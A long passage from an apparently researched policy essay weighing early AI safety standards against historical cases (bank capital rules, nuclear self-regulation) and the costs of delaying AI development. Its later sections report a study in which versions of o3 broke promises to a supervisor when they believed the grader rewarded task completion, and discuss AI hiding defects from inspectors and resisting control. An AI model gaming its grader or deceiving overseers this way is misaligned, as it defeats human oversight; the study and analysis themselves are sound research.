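The 8% figure was a compromise that a dozen countries could accept. Nobody had calculated that it was the right amount of capital, even though people understood bank failures well in 1988, after centuries of them. The committee consulted banks before publishing the final text. It rejected changes that would have altered the "competitive neutrality" of the rules, according to a note from the BIS (the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the committee). The committee had no legal power, so each country wrote the Accord into its own regulations. *General Risk-Based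 Capital Rules* reports that four American agencies did so in 1989.

The crude weights made the rules easy to apply but also to game. A bank needed as much capital for a loan to the safest company as for a loan to one close to bankruptcy. If the bank in the example replaced loans that lose 0.2% a year on average with riskier ones that lose 3%, its expected losses would rise from $80,000 to $1.2 million a year, but its required capital would stay at $4.8 million. Since risky borrowers pay more interest, banks had an incentive to make the switch. Banks also offered companies credit lines lasting 364 days, because an unused promise to lend required no capital if it lasted a year or less.

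The committee tried to fix this in 2004 by letting large banks calculate some risk weights with their own models. This gave banks an incentive to build models that made their assets look safe. In July 2007 Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, announced a higher dividend after regulators approved its models, a decision that reduced the capital it needed. Two months later the bank ran short of cash because it depended on short-term borrowing, and customers queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The 1988 standards dealt almost entirely with the risk that borrowers would not repay, so a bank could meet them and still fail because it ran out of cash.

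After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee required more capital of higher quality and added rules on access to cash. It also required banks to hold capital equal to at least 3% of their total assets, regardless of their risk. A bank that held only government bonds needed no capital under the 1988 rules, but now needed $3 million for every $100 million of bonds. A simple rule like this is inaccurate but hard to game, so it works well as a check on a more precise one. For a similar reason, AI developers could combine perplexity or capability tests with a limit on computing power.

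Opponents of early standards can reasonably cite the Basel Accord as a warning, because it encouraged banks to exploit gaps in the rules and may have made supervisors too confident. But it also got competing countries to accept the same costly minimum, which had seemed very difficult. Those countries revised it together when it failed, although only after a crisis that put millions of people out of work.

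### Nuclear power

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, and about half the core melted. There were no known deaths, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. A valve of the same kind had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had noticed in time, but those at Three Mile Island had never heard about the incident.

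By 1979 the physics of reactors was well understood, but the nuclear industry had paid too little attention to training and to how operators behave in an emergency. Before the end of that year, the companies that owned nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended this. INPO collects incident reports and sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each member. It writes its own performance objectives, which are meant to exceed the legal minimum.

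INPO relies largely on peer pressure among its members. It grades every plant and reveals the grades at a private meeting of chief executives. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, the grades also affect insurance costs, and INPO can take its complaints to a company's board and press the board to shut a plant down. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

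The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, explains that the industry supported INPO because any one company's actions affected them all. Another serious accident might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, takes its title from this situation and describes the industry's self-regulation as a surprising success.

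Devanney, a critic of the NRC, gives a more financial explanation. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires plant owners to help pay if the damage from an accident at any plant in the country exceeds that plant's insurance, so the owners in effect insured one another. But each owner's share was then limited to $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small compared with a reactor's value, so fear of losing the whole industry was probably a stronger motive.

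Peer pressure also needed a regulator behind it. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. The company had been able to ignore INPO's criticism until the NRC stopped the plant from earning money.

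Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor a year around 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO was one cause, but the NRC had also tightened its rules, and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

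Some critics think the NRC came to rely on INPO too much. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the government watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". The public cannot easily judge whether the critics are right, because INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. Confidentiality may make plant staff more honest with inspectors, but people living near a badly run plant may never find out about its problems.

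INPO had little effect on competition because most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region. James Ellis, who headed INPO, listed these monopolies among the differences between nuclear power and other industries in slides for CISAC, a research centre at Stanford University. He added that nuclear companies used almost identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from each other. AI developers, by contrast, sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's report showed.

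### Can a standard come before the accident?

The table compares the four histories.

| Question | Steam boilers | Recombinant DNA | Bank capital | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did people understand? | Much about steam, less about how metal cracks | Very little about the risk | Much about bank failures, less about how to measure risk | Much about reactors, less about operators |
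| Had serious harm occurred? | Thousands of deaths | No | Large losses on foreign loans | A ruined reactor, but no known deaths |
| Who wrote the standard? | A state board, then a committee of engineers and makers | Scientists, then NIH | Central banks and supervisors | The companies' own institute |
| Who enforced it? | States, cities and insurers | NIH and university committees | National regulators | INPO, with help from insurers and the NRC |
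| What did it do to competition? | Opened a national market | Little at first, then favoured one insulin team | Reduced the advantage of banks with little capital | Little |

Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which people agreed on a standard before serious harm occurred. The other three industries acted after accidents or losses, and boiler makers acted very late. This favours the critics, but it is better evidence of what moves people to act than of when they could have acted. By 1849 the US government had distributed 10,000 copies of a report explaining the Franklin Institute's findings on boilers. Factory boilers went without a state code for almost another 60 years, and ignorance can't explain all of that delay. Many Americans believed during that time that owners' self-interest would keep the public safe.

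People have written useful safety rules without a complete theory. Boiler engineers used a safety factor, biologists used weakened bacteria, and bank supervisors used a rough percentage. The best argument for an early baseline is that people can often limit a danger they don't fully understand, provided that they allow a generous margin and revise the rule as they learn. NIH relaxed its guidelines once the evidence allowed it, which shows that strict early rules don't have to be permanent.

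The best argument against agreeing on minimum requirements first is that early safeguards often address the wrong problem. Boilermakers added safety valves and lead plugs decades before they understood why boilers exploded, and the explosions continued. Bank regulators understood their subject better when they wrote the Basel rules, but they still left out the kind of failure that brought down Northern Rock. Biologists were luckier, because containment works against almost any microbe, whatever makes it dangerous. If AI has no equally general safeguard, an early list of requirements could give people confidence without making them much safer.

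Which of these arguments applies depends on the requirement. Securing model weights and running untested agents in sealed environments resemble containment, because they protect against many dangers that nobody has identified. A pass mark on a particular test of deception is more like a lead plug, which is useful only if its designers understand how the system fails. The histories therefore support an early minimum for security, isolation and monitoring more than one that depends on measuring a model's intentions precisely.

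All four examples also led to a working institution, which is one reason people still discuss them. Attempts to agree on a standard that industries abandoned are less well known, so the four cases show that such agreements are possible, but not how often they succeed.

### Where AI differs

AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did. The NIH Guidelines appeared 23 months after the call for a pause, which was quick for regulation. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, it would grow more than fiftyfold in 23 months. ASME took about four years to write its first boiler code, but boiler pressures rose only gradually during that time. An AI standard that took four years to write would probably cover systems that nobody used any more. Berg's committee avoided this problem by asking for the pause first and writing the rules during it.

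AI also has no settled measure of failure. Boiler explosions were easy to recognise, so insurers could count them each year and see whether safety was improving. An AI agent that ignores its instructions may do no visible damage, and two companies may disagree about whether it misbehaved. Without an agreed way to count these failures, nobody can calculate a trend like the one for steamboats.

The lack of a measure also makes it hard to set a safety margin. An engineer can compare a boiler's working pressure with the pressure that would burst it because both are in the same units. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before a given set of safeguards would fail, so a developer can't promise to stay at a fifth of that level. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, draws a related warning from Japan, citing research that found nuclear governance there before the 2011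 Fukushima accident had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Plants followed formal procedures while critical safety problems persisted, which is more likely when people measure compliance instead of danger.

The small number of frontier developers should make an agreement easier. Brennan counts 75 boiler manufacturers registered with the National Board in 1924, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. But each developer has more to gain from breaking an agreement than a boiler maker did. A state could stop its factories from installing an unsafe boiler, whereas anyone with suitable hardware can copy a model whose weights are public.

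It is also unclear whether an accident at one AI company would harm the others, as it would have in the nuclear industry. A disaster could bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller accident might send the company's customers to a rival, which would give the rival no reason to help prevent it. Sharing incident reports is the part of INPO's approach that AI companies could adopt most easily, since they can warn each other about a dangerous failure without revealing how they train their models.

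The last difference is that the worst harm from AI might be impossible to recover from. Boiler engineers could learn from thousands of explosions because each one destroyed only a building or a boat, and the survivors could improve the design. Long before today's AI, Leveson warned that in some computer-controlled systems "even a few accidents may be disastrous". If the first serious loss of control over AI could be irreversible, developers can't wait for accidents to show them the right standard. This argument will be less persuasive to people who think such a disaster is very unlikely, and they can point out that scientists at Asilomar also feared a catastrophe that never came.

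*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who look to nuclear safety for lessons on domestic AI rules are mostly optimistic. Part of their optimism rests on learning from near misses as well as accidents. Boiler inspectors did this on a large scale. Fitch reports that they found almost 1.7 million defects in the ten years to 1915, about a tenth of them dangerous, giving many owners a chance to make repairs before an explosion. The July attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage, gave AI developers a similar chance. Unlike a boiler, however, an AI system that recognises an inspection might hide its defects.

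## What extra time would buy and what it would cost

The sixth premise is that the benefit of extra time outweighs the harm from delay. Amodei writes that proposals to pause AI always raised the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks such proposals made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability and used it to advance alignment.

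Current proposals would delay development by less than that. Häggström supposes that Anthropic will need six more generations of Claude to reach critical levels once recursive self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days in total. Lifland estimates that even the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would postpone full automation of AI research by only about two months.

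An extra year or two may also be too little. Lifland does not expect anyone to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI in that time, even with the companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI to speed up safety research. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, so the disagreement is about much more capable ones.

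### Whether the groundwork can come first

A baseline rests on the assumption that developers can do some of the necessary safety work before they build the more capable system. Many researchers doubt this, because they learn about a system mainly by building and testing it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes this idea in a model of when to launch AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). In the model, researchers make only moderate progress on safety before AGI exists, because they don't know which algorithms it will use. Once it exists, they can run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails and use it to help with the research.

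Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" just after developers build AGI, with very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and then fast progress for about a year. Progress would then return to its earlier pace for several years and eventually become very slow. A pause would therefore achieve most just after developers had built AGI and before they deployed it widely. In some of his scenarios, developers should speed up beforehand and use the time they save for this later pause.

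Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since long before today's models, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that developers can only practise their methods on systems too weak to defeat those methods. A stronger system may behave differently because it could succeed in escaping or resisting control. The first real test of the methods would then come when a failure might be final, with no chance to learn from it and try again.

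Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of MIRI's leading figures, therefore want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom writes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, and suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely. So their answer to Amodei's question is to spend the time producing more able researchers, which would take decades.

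Bostrom's late pause also depends on developers being able to study AGI safely before they release it. The July attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a dangerous system may do harm during the period Bostrom wants to use for safety work. But the attack did little damage and taught developers a great deal, which supports the view that they can learn from failures as they build more capable systems.

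### An experiment on pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what a model does. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two kinds of model behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way for developers to tell them apart.

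The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. If the model mainly cares about the grader, the two copies should behave very differently. The researchers first tried a version of this method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though less reliably for a model trained to please users.

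They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
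|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted. A test that tempted models to falsify regulatory reports produced a similar pattern. The researchers also gave models beliefs about trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, but the increase was smaller and less certain on some sets, and the researchers don't know why.

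These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not measure how often the models people use behave this way. They do show that ordinary capability training can make a model focus more on its grader. Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training would fix this, because a model that correctly guesses the grading criteria gets the same reward as one that means well.

The study gives MIRI's researchers some support. Anyone who had tested only the early version would have found a modest effect and might have concluded the model was fairly safe. But the study also supports those who want to learn by building, since researchers could not have observed the stronger effect if OpenAI hadn't trained the later version.

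However, safety researchers don't always need the newest model. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and this study appeared 15 months later. If developers stopped building more capable systems for a year, researchers could still learn plenty from existing ones. They would gain more from a delay if developers gave them access to those models, including versions from partway through training, as OpenAI did here.

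### Letting AI do the research

OpenAI hopes to speed up safety research by automating it. In 2023 it announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher, and AI now does much of the company's research. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*).

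Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nonetheless wants a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki holds that developers have so far steered progress towards recursive self-improvement and automated alignment researchers, and could steer it differently. OpenAI would reportedly hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but would also need common safety requirements and international coordination.

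Some evidence suggests that automated alignment research works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes and used the test results to improve the method. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop their own methods. The best automated methods beat the human ones and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

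The agents had public tests for checking whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to judge. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, an important gap because reinforcement learning made o3 more responsive to its grader.

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment means and how to measure it, and making a particular system more aligned. AI agents are best suited to running experiments. But people often find that designing a good test is the hardest part, and Cotton-Barratt counts this as conceptual work. If AI mainly speeds up experiments, a delay would be most valuable for developing tests that people can trust, which minimum safety requirements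 also need.

The harder problem with OpenAI's plan is that it may be circular. People would rely on research by one AI system to find out whether a similar system is trustworthy. A system that optimizes for its grader's approval could write a reassuring safety report because its reviewers reward such reports.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. The research would end in an estimate of the probability that the next system is secretly working against its developers. Nobody has clear criteria for judging such an estimate, and human judgment on these questions is systematically flawed. AI agents trained on human judgments would also make undetected errors, and these would probably be harder to notice than human researchers' errors. In most fields, researchers eventually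 correct their errors by trying again, but according to the paper, they can't count on this in alignment.

Automated research may reduce the time developers need for problems they can measure. The evidence that it would let them skip a delay altogether is weaker, because they would still have to check the AI system doing the research.

### What a delay costs

The most direct downside of waiting is that people would receive the benefits of AI later. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and hopes that superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. But a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths only if superintelligence could save everyone as soon as it arrived. Even with excellent AI, many new treatments would still have to go through clinical trials and then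 reach people around the world.

Waiting could also let less careful rivals catch up. Chinese developers of open models are only months behind on some measures, and the leading American companies are even closer to one another. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a pseudonymous critique by CA23 (2026), describes Anthropic's apparent plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can control, then using its lead to work on alignment. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, far short of Amodei's year or two. If Anthropic waits and its rivals don't, it may have no time left for alignment work when it most needs it.

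Computing power and better methods could also accumulate during a delay, a problem known as overhang. Suppose the computing power available for training triples each year, and better methods double what developers can do with it. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year. If developers stop training larger models for two years but keep buying chips and doing research, they could make a 36-fold jump when they resume. Safety researchers would have had two more years to prepare, but little experience with systems of intermediate capability.

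Developers could make the jump smaller by agreeing to raise the limit in steps, much as Pachocki has proposed. They could also slow research during the wait, so that they would have fewer new methods when it ended. Neither measure would stop chipmakers from producing better hardware.

Bostrom also lists political ways for a pause to backfire. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need more. If the rules exempt national security, developers may move their work into secret military programmes. A temporary halt might also become permanent, so that nobody receives the benefits. A baseline carries less risk of a permanent halt than an open-ended pause does if it specifies what developers must do to continue and they are able to do it.

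### A break-even calculation

A simple formula can help compare these costs with the benefits. A delay is worthwhile if

Δp × V > d × c

where Δp is how much the delay lowers the probability of a disaster, V is the value that the disaster would destroy, d is the length of the delay in years and c is the cost of each year.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) provides a way to estimate V. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of economic output per head. The US has about 340 million people, so a disaster that killed all of them would destroy about $3,400 trillion of value, even without counting future generations or anyone abroad.

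The table applies the formula to a one-year delay, using two invented sets of assumptions. In the worried case, the delay costs 5% of the roughly $30 trillion the US produces each year. In the hopeful case, AI would soon prevent half of the roughly 3 million deaths in the US each year, so the delay would mean 1.5 million more deaths, each valued at $10 million.

| | Worried about AI | Hopeful about AI |
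|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probability of disaster | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |
| Value at stake | $3,400 trillion | $3,400 trillion |
| Benefit of a one-year delay | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Cost of a one-year delay | $1.5 trillion | $15 trillion |
| Is the delay worthwhile? | Yes | No |
| Fall needed to break even | 0.04 points | 0.44 points |

Waiting is still worthwhile in the worried case if only one of its inputs changes to the hopeful figure. With the higher cost, the benefit is $34 trillion and the cost is $15 trillion. With the smaller fall in risk, the benefit is $3.4 trillion and the cost is $1.5 trillion. If both inputs change, the cost exceeds the benefit.

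The size of the possible harm matters even more, so it is important here whether the first premise, that more capable systems could do grave harm, is right. Suppose the worst plausible outcome is a $1 trillion cyberattack rather than the death of everyone. In the worried case, a year's delay would then bring $10 billion in benefits and cost $1.5 trillion. Even if the delay were certain to prevent the attack, it would cost more than it saved. Someone who expects no harm larger than this should therefore prefer cheaper safeguards or a much shorter delay.

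The calculation also depends on whether waiting lowers the risk at all. If developers spend the year on research that doesn't work, Δp is zero. If they lose their lead to a more reckless company, Δp may be negative, and a larger value at stake then makes the delay worse. People who disagree about whether safety work can come before more capable systems therefore disagree largely about Δp. Developers should stop waiting when another year would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify the delay.

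Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. For a 1% risk from AI over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. At least 1% would be justified in most of Jones's scenarios. But Jones estimates how much to spend on reducing risk, not how long to delay development. If more spending could achieve the same safety without a delay, it might be the better choice. A delay is easier to defend for work that takes time regardless of spending, such as running a long experiment or negotiating a treaty.

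### Bostrom's estimate of when to launch

Bostrom counts the benefits of AI more generously and considers only people who are alive now. They would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone would then increase average life expectancy if

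(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the very long lives that Bostrom expects. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the gamble would be worthwhile only for a risk below 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting a year or two, which Bostrom treats separately. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now. Bostrom's assumptions imply that about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, so a one-year delay would have to lower the risk to about 18% to leave people with as many expected years of life. That fall of 2 percentage points is about 45 times the break-even figure in the worried case above.

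Bostrom often finds that some delay is best, usually a few years at most unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. If safety improves very quickly, there is soon little reason to keep waiting, and waiting also achieves little if safety barely improves. But if the risk is also extremely high in that second case, the best choice in his model is never to launch.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer for a safer one. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The reply conceded this, but added that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for parents is a reason to hurry.

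Counting future generations could change the answer much more. Bostrom leaves them for possible later work but warns that they matter to any overall judgment. In a 2003 paper, he found that even very long delays can be best if future people count and waiting lowers the risk of extinction. The 2026 results are therefore not a case for hurrying if one gives future people substantial weight.

### Institutions and resilience

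Another objection is that both the dangers and the benefits may arrive later than these calculations assume. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that a technology can transform society without being a superintelligent agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), where they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will mostly determine how fast AI affects society.

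Kapoor and colleagues sort responses to AI by how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing capabilities. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to accept that AI is transformative and work on reforming the institutions that limit its effects, a combination they consider neglected. For example, if AI finds drugs faster than companies can test them, researchers could look for faster ways to run clinical trials.

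They take recursive self-improvement seriously too, but think people may be measuring it badly. Most tests use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI does much worse on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. OpenAI's figure of three days of AI work for each human day measures the amount of work, so it doesn't show whether AI can produce original research of this kind. If it can't yet, the most dangerous systems may be further away than Amodei fears, which would give developers more time to prepare without a formal delay.

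This view affects both sides of the break-even calculation. If hospitals and regulators adopt AI slowly, delaying a model by six months may postpone few of its medical benefits. Some harms may spread slowly for the same reason, but a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital doesn't need anyone's approval. A delay could therefore prevent some misuse while postponing fewer medical benefits than Bostrom's numbers imply.

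Kapoor and colleagues consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A hospital is more resilient if it fixes software weaknesses quickly and can keep treating patients while its computers are down. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, including one from a developer that never joined an agreement. This matters because Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

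Resilience and a baseline mostly complement each other against misuse, though they could compete for money and political attention, especially if officials thought that regulating a handful of companies was enough. A baseline might keep a model with dangerous hacking skills off the market until open models catch up a few months later. That delay is much more useful if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their systems. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that slowing change "can buy valuable time", though they object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

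Resilience is a weaker substitute for prevention when the risk is loss of control. Society can recover from a damaged network, but perhaps not from a system that can defeat every attempt to stop it. People who think such a system is likely soon will want developers to meet strict requirements before building it, however well prepared everyone else is. Those who expect human institutions to keep AI's effects gradual have more reason to invest in resilience and accept only short delays.
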